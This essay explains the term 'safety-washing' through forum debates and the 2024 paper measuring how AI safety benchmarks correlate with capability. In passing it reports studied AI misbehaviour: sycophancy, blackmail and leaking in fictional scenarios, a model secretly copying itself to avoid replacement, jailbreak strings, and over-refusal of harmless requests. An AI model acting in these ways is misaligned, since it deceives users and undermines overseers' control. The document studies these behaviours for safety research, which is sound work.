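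Scholl asked about a conflict of interest in a comment under the same announcement, without calling anything safety-washing. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, and Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky replied that the conflict was significant and wasn't going away, that readers would have to decide how to weigh it, and that he had publicly said the world would pause if it were up to him. Scholl's question was more useful than the general label would have been, because it was about a specific interest and Karnofsky could answer it.

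### Does safety-washing require intent?

A later LessWrong argument about Anthropic's fellows program, in which newer researchers work under a mentor, exposed a disagreement over whether safety-washing requires intent, which the early posts had left open. A critic had attacked two of the program's papers as harmful. A defender replied that at least four of the program's six pieces of research were aimed at safety and that the mentors cared about it. The defender also argued that safety-washing, at least in the sense modeled on greenwashing, requires intent, so "accidental safetywashing" makes no more sense than accidental first-degree murder.

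Another participant flatly denied this, arguing that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming and that in any other industry people would be suspicious of, for example, "cigarette safety" researchers at a tobacco company. The participant thought research at an AI company counts as safety-washing when the company's financial and reputational interests explain the research's mistakes better than a neutral concern about risk does. This can happen without the researchers noticing, because people are good at rationalizing. The participant had not looked into the two papers and was not accusing their authors.

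A second defender was surprised that anyone used the word this way and had taken it as a personal attack. The defender knew several of the researchers, was confident that they sincerely cared about safety, and preferred the simpler explanation that some of them might be wrong. If they were safety-washing on purpose, the defender expected that at least a few true believers would have quit and said so. The advocate of the broader definition replied that silence proved very little, and that some people who had worked closely with Anthropic would describe it as safety-washing but had signed non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic had said it did not plan to enforce these agreements.

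One commenter suggested, partly as a joke, calling accidental safety-washing "safetywishing". Another doubted that a gentler word would help, because the accused were reacting to being held morally responsible, and their critics did hold them responsible regardless of intent.

The broader definition is more realistic, since an organization can mislead people without anyone planning to. But it is very hard to test, because a critic has to show that a mistake suits the company and that the researcher would not have made it elsewhere. The definition's advocate admitted that this is generally hard to judge. The narrower definition requires proof of intent, which is also hard to establish, and it would exclude MathiasKB's case, since he had mainly deceived himself.

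### Summits, policies and evaluations

Other writers applied the word to governments and to company policies. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an unfinished draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the organizers of the Paris AI Action Summit of safety-washing. France had dropped "safety" from the conference's name and made it one of five topics. The draft quotes the only paragraph on safety in the summit's statement, which promised further work on "information integrity" and transparency. Safety appeared under the heading "Trust and Safety," and the draft interprets this as putting trust first, as someone selling a product would.

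The author argues that AI safety had become important enough for governments and companies to say they supported it, but not important enough to make them do more. That explanation fits the summit statement, but it fits another of the draft's examples less well. US Vice President JD Vance openly told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, so he wasn't pretending to provide it.

A commenter agreed that safety-washing was "all over the place" but was surprised that the draft spared Anthropic and the forum itself. The commenter wrote that many people in the community made excuses for the big AI companies, either because they profited from them or because they had turned themselves into people those companies would hire. The commenter contrasted AI with synthetic virology, where few people from the same community start companies to handle dangerous viruses more responsibly than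 their competitors.

Evaluations, or "evals," are tests that show what an AI system can do, including whether it has dangerous abilities. Forum writers connected them with safety-washing as early as February 2023, when a post on how evaluations might or might not prevent catastrophes linked to Vaintrob. Later, in a comment on a funder's call for proposals to build better evaluations, a user named Søren called the leading companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and described them as roadmaps to a future nobody would survive. He thought evaluations fed into this kind of governance, which he considered ineffective. One of the people behind the call replied that companies were not the main audience for the results, and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't be what decides in the long term which models get released.

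*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (March 2026) made the fullest attack on evaluations. The LessWrong post, by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, links to Scholl's post and makes an equivalent accusation without using the word "safety-washing". It accuses the evaluators themselves: METR and Apollo Research, which are independent, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

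The author made three complaints. The first was that evaluations are useful only if a law forces companies to act on bad results, and the author said no such law existed. The second was that evaluators assume companies may carry on until someone proves a particular system dangerous, when companies should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone. The third was that evaluators call themselves independent although companies decide whether and when they get access to the models. Insiders had told the author that they couldn't criticize the companies publicly without losing that access. METR's chief executive had said in an interview that its work so far did not amount to meaningful oversight, partly because of non-disclosure agreements. The author concluded that evaluators "de facto help with [the companies'] PR."

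The third complaint is closest to safety-washing. The author thinks that if a seemingly independent evaluator tests a model and says nothing about extinction, policymakers will conclude that the risk isn't urgent. But the post also quotes AISI's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe." A company could still exploit AISI's testing of its model, but AISI has contradicted the most misleading claim the company could make, which is that AISI found the model safe.

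Several replies disputed the first complaint. One listed laws in the European Union, New York, California, Texas and South Korea, and said that evaluators had often helped get such rules passed. Another pointed out that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires external evaluations for the most serious risks. Others argued that lawmakers find it easier to require tests that already exist, so it made sense to develop them before there was a law. These replies refute the claim that there is no regulation, but most don't show that a bad result would stop a release. The author said they knew of no outside evaluation that had ever blocked, delayed or constrained a release.

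The post's evidence about personal connections got a mixed reception. The post listed evaluators who had worked for AI companies and noted that the head of safety at the American counterpart of AISI had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. One commenter, who agreed with the main argument, replied that the two had shared the house nine years earlier and asked for evidence that it had affected anyone's work. Another said that regulators and companies will inevitably hire the same people because the field, like finance, is short of experts. A third thought the connections mattered because evaluators and company staff belong to the same social circle and share many beliefs, and wanted a competent team from outside that circle to start testing models.

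## How did a 2024 paper turn the accusation into a measurement?

Forum users who accused a company of safety-washing had little evidence beyond its website, its public promises and what they knew about its staff. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), a team from the Center for AI Safety, proposed a way to check one version of the accusation with numbers. A company can cite a higher score on a safety benchmark to show that its new model is safer. The team checked whether those scores rise anyway as models become more capable. If they do, a company could train a bigger model, do nothing extra to make it safe, and still announce progress on safety. The team concluded that around half of the benchmarks it examined allowed this.

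### A narrower definition

In the abstract of the version they put online in July 2024, the researchers describe safety-washing as a practice "where capability improvements are misrepresented as safety advancements." This definition covers only part of what forum users had meant. A company that promotes a powerless safety team is safety-washing by Vaintrob's definition but not by this one, because it isn't misrepresenting a capability improvement. The forum complaint closest to the researchers' definition was TW123's, that authors were presenting capabilities papers as safety papers.

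The researchers also write that people can exploit the vagueness of "AI safety," "intentionally or not," to present gains in capability as gains in safety. So although "misrepresented" might suggest an intent to mislead, they don't think safety-washing requires one. LessWrong users later divided over the same question in the argument about Anthropic's fellows.

The paper's 144 references include neither Scholl's post nor Vaintrob's, although they do include a Reddit community's FAQ. However, the paper's note on contributions credits Hendrycks, its last author, with the idea for the paper and all the major decisions about its framing, and he knew Scholl's post from the 2022 comment thread. He could still have heard the word somewhere else first.

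Hendrycks had also used the term in earlier research. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, warns AI developers against safety-washing in a discussion of how organizations become careless. It calls misrepresenting capabilities work as a safety improvement "another way" in which safety-washing can happen. The 2024 paper narrowed the definition from several forms to this one.

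The team presented the paper on December 12, 2024, at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, according to the conference's poster page. The term appears in the title there but not in the abstract. The abstract makes only the statistical claim that differences in general capability explain much of the variation in many safety scores, which a reader could accept without accusing anyone of safety-washing.

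### One score for capability

To compare safety with capability, the researchers first needed a single number to represent each model's capability. They tested 26 chat models and 27 base models. A base model has only learned to continue text, and developers train it further to make a chat model, which can follow instructions and hold a conversation. They analyzed the two groups separately because this extra training can change how a model behaves on a safety test.

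These were all open models that anyone could download, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The team mostly left out closed models because some tests need the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer, which was hard to calculate for closed models. The team did test OpenAI's GPT-4o on fewer capability tests, and it scored clearly higher than the open models. But the main results include no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies that forum users had accused.

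Each model took twelve capability tests, including school mathematics problems, competition mathematics, medical exam questions and puzzles about everyday physical situations. The researchers then combined the results in three steps:

1. They put the scores in a matrix, which is a table with one row for each model and one column for each test.
2. They standardized the scores, so that each one showed how far a model was above or below the average on that test. If the average is 60 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 10, a model that scores 70 gets +1. Without this step, a test with widely spread scores would count for more than a test with closely bunched ones.
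3. They calculated the *first principal component*. This is a set of weights, one per test. Multiplying a model's standardized scores by the weights and adding up the results gives its *capabilities score*. Of all the possible sets of weights of the same overall size, this set spreads the models out the most.

The capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variation between chat models and 78.3% of the variation between base models. If the twelve tests measured unrelated abilities, the best single score would account for only about a twelfth, or 8%. A model that did well on one capability test usually did well on the others too, so it makes sense to rank the models on one scale. Among the chat models, the scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen1.5 to 4.85 for a large model from the French company Mistral, with an average of about zero. The scores only compare these models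 with one another.

In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post accompanying the paper, a reader asked why the team had used the principal component instead of simply averaging the test scores. A co-author replied that an average gives every test the same weight, while the principal component gives more weight to tests that better distinguish the models. The co-author thought this was more principled but suspected that plain averages would lead to very similar conclusions.

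### Comparing two rankings

The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on a safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are mostly unrelated. The researchers called the result the benchmark's *capabilities correlation*.

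Here is a made-up case with five models and two safety tests. Rank 1 is the lowest score and rank 5 the highest.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 2 |

When there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks.

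On test A, only Y and Z rank differently than they do on capability, each by one place, so *S* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On test B, the squared differences in rank are 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, so *S* is 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

A company could easily use test A for safety-washing by releasing a more capable model, which would probably score higher whether or not anyone had worked on its safety. On test B, a more capable model would be slightly more likely to score lower, so something other than capability would have to explain a high score.

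The paper gives correlations as percentages, so these would be 90% and −30%. A correlation of 90% means that the two rankings are very similar, not that capability accounts for 90% of a model's safety score. The researchers reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They called any correlation below 40% low, including negative ones.

A rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are. If the weakest model scored 70 on a safety test, the strongest scored 71 and the others fell in between in order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but a one-point improvement is too small for anyone to advertise. The researchers therefore also looked at the *slope*, which is how much the safety score rises with the capabilities score. They did not think a benchmark with a high correlation and a low slope was necessarily open to safety-washing. A commenter on the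 companion post suggested that reporting how much the scores vary between models would be clearer. A co-author agreed, and admitted that the team hadn't thought very closely about whether slopes would be better than correlations. They had mainly wanted one standard measure for every benchmark.

They also calculated a *compute correlation*, which compares the models' safety ranking with their ranking by the computation used to train them. They estimated this computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this comes to about 8.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Among the base models, the capabilities score and the estimated computation had a 96.5% correlation. A high compute correlation suggests that a developer could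 raise a safety score just by spending more on training.

### High and low correlations

The table gives results for chat models on ten of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | To score well, a model has to... | Capabilities correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | answer questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognize everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | choose the true answer over common misconceptions | 81.2% |
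| MT-Bench | give good answers in a short conversation, as graded by another AI model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | answer graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| GCG jailbreaks | refuse harmful requests that end in a computer-generated string meant to defeat the refusal | −28.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | avoid using stereotypes to fill in missing information | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoid harming others while pursuing goals in text-based games | −49.9% |
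| Sycophancy | avoid simply agreeing with the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | lack knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The compute correlations were mostly similar. For example, they were 91.6% for QuALITY, 81.6% for ETHICS and −91.1% for WMDP biosecurity.

GPQA tests graduate-level science, but it is counted as a safety benchmark because it and QuALITY come from research on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that do things their human supervisors don't fully understand. This research needs questions that are too hard for the supervisor, and GPQA provides them. Ren and colleagues found that the scores added little to what the capability tests already measured. They also argued that many scalable oversight methods are just general improvements in question answering. The correlations support the first point much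 better than the second. They show that a higher GPQA score is not evidence of a safer model, but the researchers did not use them to test whether any oversight method works.

The MT-Bench result concerns "alignment" in the common sense of training a model to give answers that people like. People tend to prefer answers that are correct and well written, so it isn't surprising that more capable models do better. Two similar benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of about 60%.

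The negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to look *less* safe. With WMDP this is nearly true by definition, as the researchers acknowledged, since the benchmark rewards a model for not knowing things. It still matters for their argument. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but also know more about weapons, so it isn't necessarily safer in general, though people sometimes assume it is. The sycophancy result is more informative because the test's design didn't guarantee it. Among both base and chat models, the more capable ones were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

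### Two tests with the same subject

The correlation often depended less on a benchmark's subject than on how its makers had written and scored it. BBQ, a test of social bias, is the clearest example. One of its questions might describe an old man and a young man in a computer shop and ask which of them is bad with technology. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't give the answer, so the model should reply that it can't tell. In the disambiguated version, an extra sentence gives the answer, which makes the question closer to a test of reading comprehension. The correlation was −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the disambiguated ones.

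The BBQ paper clearly presented the disambiguated questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. But Ren and colleagues, citing the technical report on Google's Gemma models, say that prominent developers "such as Google DeepMind" still often report the disambiguated score as a measure of safety. This accusation is much more specific than most of those on the forums, and anyone can check it by reading the Gemma report. The report could confirm that a company put a reading score under the heading of safety, but not that anyone there meant to mislead.

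TruthfulQA's correlation varied in a similar way. The figure in the table is for a multiple-choice version. When chat models had to write their own answers and got credit for any true answer, the correlation fell to 32.8%. But "I have no comment" counts as true on that version, so a model can score well by being unhelpful. When answers also had to be informative, the correlation rose to 72.9%.

In machine ethics, Ren and colleagues saw a possible difference between knowledge and behavior. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize a moral consideration, and more capable models are better at recognizing most things. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to act. A model, like a person, could know that lying is wrong and lie anyway. But the researchers warned against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because plausible arguments had often failed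 to predict their results.

The paper listed "dubious" arguments for and against working on most of the areas it studied. One is that robustness to attacks is separate from intelligence, since a person who is more resistant to poison isn't any smarter. Another is that no truly superintelligent system would fall for a simple trick, so the problem will go away by itself. The measurements did not consistently support either argument. ANLI, a language test made of questions that had fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5%, while the three jailbreak tests all had negative correlations. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading sentences to an older set of language tests, had a correlation of 65.5%, about the same as that of the original questions.

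The researchers concluded from this that "alignment theory" was a counterproductive guide to safety research. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* they explained that they meant only abstract, many-step arguments about how deep learning will behave, and that other conceptual work had been useful. Even this narrower claim goes beyond their evidence, because Hendrycks wrote the lists of arguments himself and nobody asked alignment theorists to predict the correlations before the team measured them.

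### Why one calibration score tracks accuracy

The researchers' clearest example of how a safety measure can turn into a capability measure is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when they can rely on a model's answer.

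Researchers commonly score calibration in two ways, and lower is better for both. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between a model's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The full version also counts the answers the model didn't choose. To calculate the *RMS calibration error*, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its share of right answers. They then square the gaps, average them and take the square root.

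Suppose one model says that it is 90% sure of every answer and gets 90% of them right. Another says that it is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have an RMS calibration error of zero. Their Brier scores are very different:

- Right 90% of the time: 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09
- Right 60% of the time: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

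The more accurate model gets a much better Brier score, although it is no better calibrated. The Brier score is the sum of a term that measures calibration error, which is zero for both models, and a *refinement term*, which the RMS calibration error leaves out. The refinement term is the accuracy at each level of confidence multiplied by one minus that accuracy, so the scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the other.

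The same thing happened with real models. Here the researchers compared calibration with accuracy on the same questions instead of with the capabilities score. Across chat models answering MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for the RMS calibration error. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%.

The Brier score can work well for comparing different ways to calibrate one model, since the model's accuracy may hardly change. It can mislead when used to compare models that differ in accuracy. A company could then make a claim that is true but selective, like the hotel's towel card. It could truthfully report that its new model has a better calibration score and leave readers to infer, perhaps wrongly, that the model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely.

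### Who gains from the confusion

Ren and colleagues suggested three ways in which capabilities work gets treated as safety work. The first is association. People tend to treat research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, even if the same paper would look like ordinary capabilities work with different authors and a slightly different framing. The second is public relations. To look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators, companies report safety scores that track capability. The third is grant applications, where researchers describe their work as safety research to appeal to funders.

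Scholl had predicted in 2022 that money would attract mislabeled projects, and Vaintrob had written about companies' public image, so association is the more original suggestion. Work can be mislabeled this way without anyone making a false claim, because readers apply the safety label themselves. The suggestion also implies that some of the people most worried about AI are responsible for the problem. The paper notes that scalable oversight had become popular with effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while few other AI researchers had taken it up.

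The correlations show that anyone who wanted to pass off a capability gain as a safety gain would have plenty of benchmarks to choose from. They don't show how often people do this, or for which of the three reasons. Finding that out would require evidence about papers, press releases and grant applications.

### What counts as safety progress

The researchers wanted people to claim an improvement in safety only if they had made *differential safety progress*, meaning an improvement beyond what comes from making models more capable. For example, suppose models at one level of capability usually score 60 on a safety test, and models at the next level usually score 70. If a company moves up a level and its score rises from 60 to 72, it can truthfully announce a gain of 12 points, but only two of them are beyond what the added capability would usually bring.

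They made three recommendations:

1. Anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation.
2. Designers should look for safety properties that don't simply rise with capability, and build benchmarks around those.
3. Developers should not claim improved safety without differential progress, and should not present highly correlated benchmarks as evidence of it. As training methods change, they should check the correlations again.

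A milder remedy would be to keep the benchmarks and ask people to use them properly, for instance by comparing safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues thought such norms were too weak. Early research on how well image classifiers cope with corrupted images used measures that controlled for general ability, but later researchers gradually returned to measures that didn't. BBQ's creators had explained what their disambiguated questions were for, but this didn't work either. The paper therefore recommends building the control into the score itself, as the RMS calibration error does. This is a change from Hendrycks's X-Risk Sheets, which relied on written explanations.

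The title of the companion post refers to the "Bitter Lesson," Rich Sutton's 2019 observation that AI methods tuned for a fixed amount of computing power eventually lose to methods that make good use of more. Ren and colleagues applied this to safety, arguing that safety researchers can leave problems that will shrink as models grow to the people already making models more capable, and concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse. The post adds that if AI systems begin to automate AI research, there may be little computing power available for safety, and safety researchers would waste their share by spending it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

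A property can still matter for safety when its benchmark correlates highly with capability. Truthfulness may be very important for safety, and the researchers would welcome an increase in it with every new model. They said that the ideal was to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. A team that found such a method would have made real progress, but once every developer had adopted it, the benchmark would show a high correlation, and later companies could take credit for improvements that came with scale. A high correlation can therefore result from earlier success in safety research and still be a reason to distrust new claims of progress.

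The recommendations are also not meant for every test. In the companion post, the researchers distinguished the benchmarks their analysis was about, which people try to improve their scores on, from "diagnostic" ones, which measure whether a model has reached some level of ability. A test used to warn that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack is supposed to track a capability, so a high correlation would be no argument against using it.

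### After publication

The Center for AI Safety explained the results to a general audience in *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. It repeated the paper's definition, but wrote in one heading that benchmarks can "safetywash" capabilities research. Forum users had accused companies, researchers and governments of safetywashing. Applying the verb to a test makes the charge less personal, but also makes it unclear who has done anything wrong.

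Some academics have since cited the paper for a broader definition of safetywashing than its own. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) is about model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's properties and limits. Citing Ren and colleagues, it describes safetywashing as creating an appearance of robust safety by disclosing information, or complying with formal metrics, in ways that do little to improve safety. Under that definition, a company could be safetywashing if it published a long, accurate document that nobody found useful, even if its model was no more capable than the last one. The capabilities correlation could not detect this. The 2026 paper recommends that disclosure rules focus on real safety outcomes, and offers a template for developers.

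## Does a high correlation with capabilities show safety-washing?

If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capabilities, someone could use it for safety-washing, but the correlation doesn't show that anyone has. Ren and colleagues mostly keep to this distinction. In the abstract they describe the correlations as "potentially enabling" safetywashing, and elsewhere they call particular benchmarks "liable" or "prone" to it. They are less careful in a passage on public relations, where they write that companies often safety-wash by reporting correlated scores. The correlations can't show that companies do this.

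To accuse a company of safety-washing, a critic also has to find a claim that its model is safer and show that extra capability would have brought the same improvement anyway. Suppose two companies publish the same score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tracks capability. One lists the score among its general results, and the other presents it as evidence that its model is safe. Only the second has made a claim that might be safety-washing. A defender of Anthropic's fellows program made a similar point on LessWrong.

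### How high is too high?

For context, Ren and colleagues note that math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Among chat models, their capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They argue that a safety benchmark with a similar correlation with capabilities is not very distinct from a capability test.

This comparison makes safety benchmarks look more like capability tests than they are. The 67.5% comes from comparing single tests with each other, while a capabilities correlation compares a safety benchmark with a score built from all twelve tests. The quirks of individual tests partly cancel out in a combined score, so correlations with it tend to be higher.

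A fairer yardstick is a typical capability test's correlation with the combined score. The combined score accounts for 70.8% of the variation between chat models. With standardized scores, that share equals the average of the twelve tests' squared correlations with the combined score, so a typical correlation is about √0.708, or 84%. By this yardstick, ETHICS (82.2%) and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (81.2%) do behave like capability tests. Chatbot Arena (62.1%) looks less like one, although the researchers call its correlation high even by the standards of capability tests.

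### When safety work grows along with capability

In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a reader called shash42 suggested another reason for the high correlations. More capable models usually come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on. If each generation is both more capable and more carefully trained to be safe, the two scores will rise together even if capability itself does not improve safety. WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, has a negative correlation with capabilities, but this could become positive without any change to the test if developers started removing such knowledge from their strongest models. shash42 added that researchers could make a benchmark's correlation look lower by including more models that had received extra safety training.

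A co-author, adamk, agreed that the correlations don't show causation and that they depend on which models and capability tests researchers choose. He thought the method made most sense for models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even from the same family. He defended the correlations as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow.

The paper's results for base models are a better reply than the one he gave. Developers do most of their safety training when they turn a base model into a chat model, so this training can't explain a correlation among base models. Among base models, the correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench. These figures are 11 to 15 points lower than for chat models, so safety training may explain part of the correlation among chat models, but probably not most of it.

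shash42's objection is a good reason not to accuse a company of safety-washing on the basis of a correlation, but a much weaker reason to trust the company's score. Even if safety training explained all of the correlation, readers who saw only the score would not know whether a particular company had done any.

Later evidence on AI agents, models that can use tools and act over many steps, suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents' failures, describes improvements in capability and safety as only partly correlated. It reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general capability improvements would predict.

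In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how often about 40 models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and how well they resisted jailbreaks. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. Among companies with at least three models in the study, and after adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking ranks and over half in the jailbreak ranks.

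Another of their tests, AgentHarm, measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Amazon's Nova Lite and Mistral Large had similar GPQA scores, 42% and 44%, but their AgentHarm safety scores were 0.76 and 0.24, where 1 is safest. The researchers warn that their results don't establish causation and that exam questions may miss abilities that matter for agents. Still, the results suggest that some safety scores reflect more than a model's general ability.

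### Properties that scale improves

Scaling up models can improve properties that matter for safety, such as truthfulness. Ren and colleagues accept this and advise safety researchers to work on the problems that scaling does not solve.

That advice is about how to divide up research, and it doesn't settle whether a company that announces such an improvement is misleading anyone. The claim "Our new model repeats fewer misconceptions" can be true and fair, whatever caused the change. By the paper's definition, the company would be safety-washing if it presented the change as the result of safety work it hadn't done, or as evidence that the model was safer in general.

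The advice also depends on why the correlation is high, which the correlation itself can't establish. If capability really improves the safety property, researchers could leave the property to scale. But they would need a better test if the benchmark measures capability and misses the property. Ren and colleagues do limit their advice to benchmarks that "meaningfully" capture a safety property. In a footnote to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they also warn that a highly correlated benchmark might fail to show how the property could diverge from capability. TruthfulQA scores, for example, could keep rising while models became more willing to deceive people about things the models know.

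### Testing a method on one model

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by measuring a single model's safety before and after applying a safety method. The model stays the same size, so scale can't explain any improvement. The method might still make the model more capable, but researchers can check for that with a capability test.

Ren and colleagues reply that such norms erode, as they did with corrupted images and BBQ. But their evidence is mixed, because they also say researchers commonly hold the model constant in out-of-distribution detection, the task of noticing when an input is unlike the model's training data. They expect strong pressure to break the norm wherever a score that correlates with capabilities becomes popular.

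That prediction is plausible, but it gives no reason to distrust a paper that followed the norm. It is more relevant to product launches, because a company that compares a new model with last year's does not hold the model constant.

### What a low correlation leaves out

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with capabilities does not mean a benchmark is good. Even a strongly negative correlation does not, as WMDP illustrates. On its biosecurity questions, a model scores worse the more dangerous knowledge it shows, and the correlation is −87.5%. If the researchers had counted right answers as successes instead, it would have been +87.5%, as one would expect of a difficult science exam.

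There is a good reason to score WMDP their way. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but that people may judge it less safe because it could help someone design a weapon. The negative correlation reflects that judgment, but it doesn't show that WMDP measures well how much a model would help a real attacker.

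A low correlation also doesn't stop a model from getting a good score for a bad reason. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks a model to decide whether 571 records of agents' behavior are safe or unsafe. Among 20 models, the correlation with MMLU depended on how the researchers scored the answers:

| Way of scoring R-Judge | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU |
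| --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | catching unsafe records without too many false alarms | 76% |
| Balanced accuracy | getting both safe and unsafe records right | 71% |
| Specificity | recognizing safe records as safe | 16% |

A model that labeled every record safe would get a perfect specificity score but be useless as a monitor. Someone who looked only for a low correlation with capabilities would still choose specificity as the measure.

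The official score, F1, has the opposite weakness, since a model can score well by always answering "unsafe". F1 combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model correctly labels. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69, which is higher than that of five of the 21 real models with usable results. Balanced accuracy gives both of these constant answers only 0.5, so it is the most sensible of the three scores despite its high correlation with capabilities.

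The researchers point out a similar problem with AgentHarm, which counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can look safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks. On R-Judge it recognized only 4% of the safe records as safe.

Jailbreak tests had low or negative correlations with capabilities in the 2024 paper, but a model could get a perfect score on them by refusing every request. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Finding out whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones requires testing it on both.

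Some flaws affect benchmarks whatever their correlation with capabilities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticize tests that describe a situation in a few lines and ask a model what it would do. One of their examples tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would have to notice the news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and could do many things besides answer yes or no. They think that treating a model's answer as a prediction of the agent's behavior relies on a strong and unsupported assumption, though they call their evidence preliminary.

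They count both ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI as tests of this kind. Of the two, only ETHICS correlated highly with capabilities, so the 2024 method would not flag MACHIAVELLI. If the criticism is right, neither test is good evidence of how an agent will behave, although ETHICS may still show how well a model predicts people's moral judgments.

Yu and colleagues found other widespread gaps in a review of 210 safety benchmarks. By their count, 81% test only for known risks, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. A benchmark could be uncorrelated with capability and still give an insult the same weight as instructions for a weapon.

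### Newer models and larger samples

The 2024 paper tested models from that year or earlier, and Ren and colleagues expected some correlations to change. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, TruthfulQA had tracked capability less closely among weaker models, and they thought the same might happen with sycophancy. They also suggest that ANLI, a language test built from questions that fooled earlier models, may once have measured something distinct from capability.

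Desai and colleagues came close to repeating the test on newer models. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They included closed models, which the 2024 paper had left out of its main results. After dropping four benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly and four with formatting problems, they grouped the remaining 48 by what each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or privacy, and compared how the models ranked.

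If the groups were accurate, rankings should agree most closely within a group. But safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others in their own group. The researchers cite the 2024 paper for a similar finding. They got broadly the same results from the 27 models released before October 2024 as from the 26 released after it, so the pattern does not seem to be limited to older models.

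For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so a more capable model would usually get a worse score. A company therefore could not necessarily safety-wash with all four kinds of benchmark.

The study provides stronger support for the earlier complaint about BBQ. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ignoring whether each correlation was positive or negative, the average was 0.15 higher for reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model, so a reader of the announcement may learn more about the model's reasoning than about its bias.

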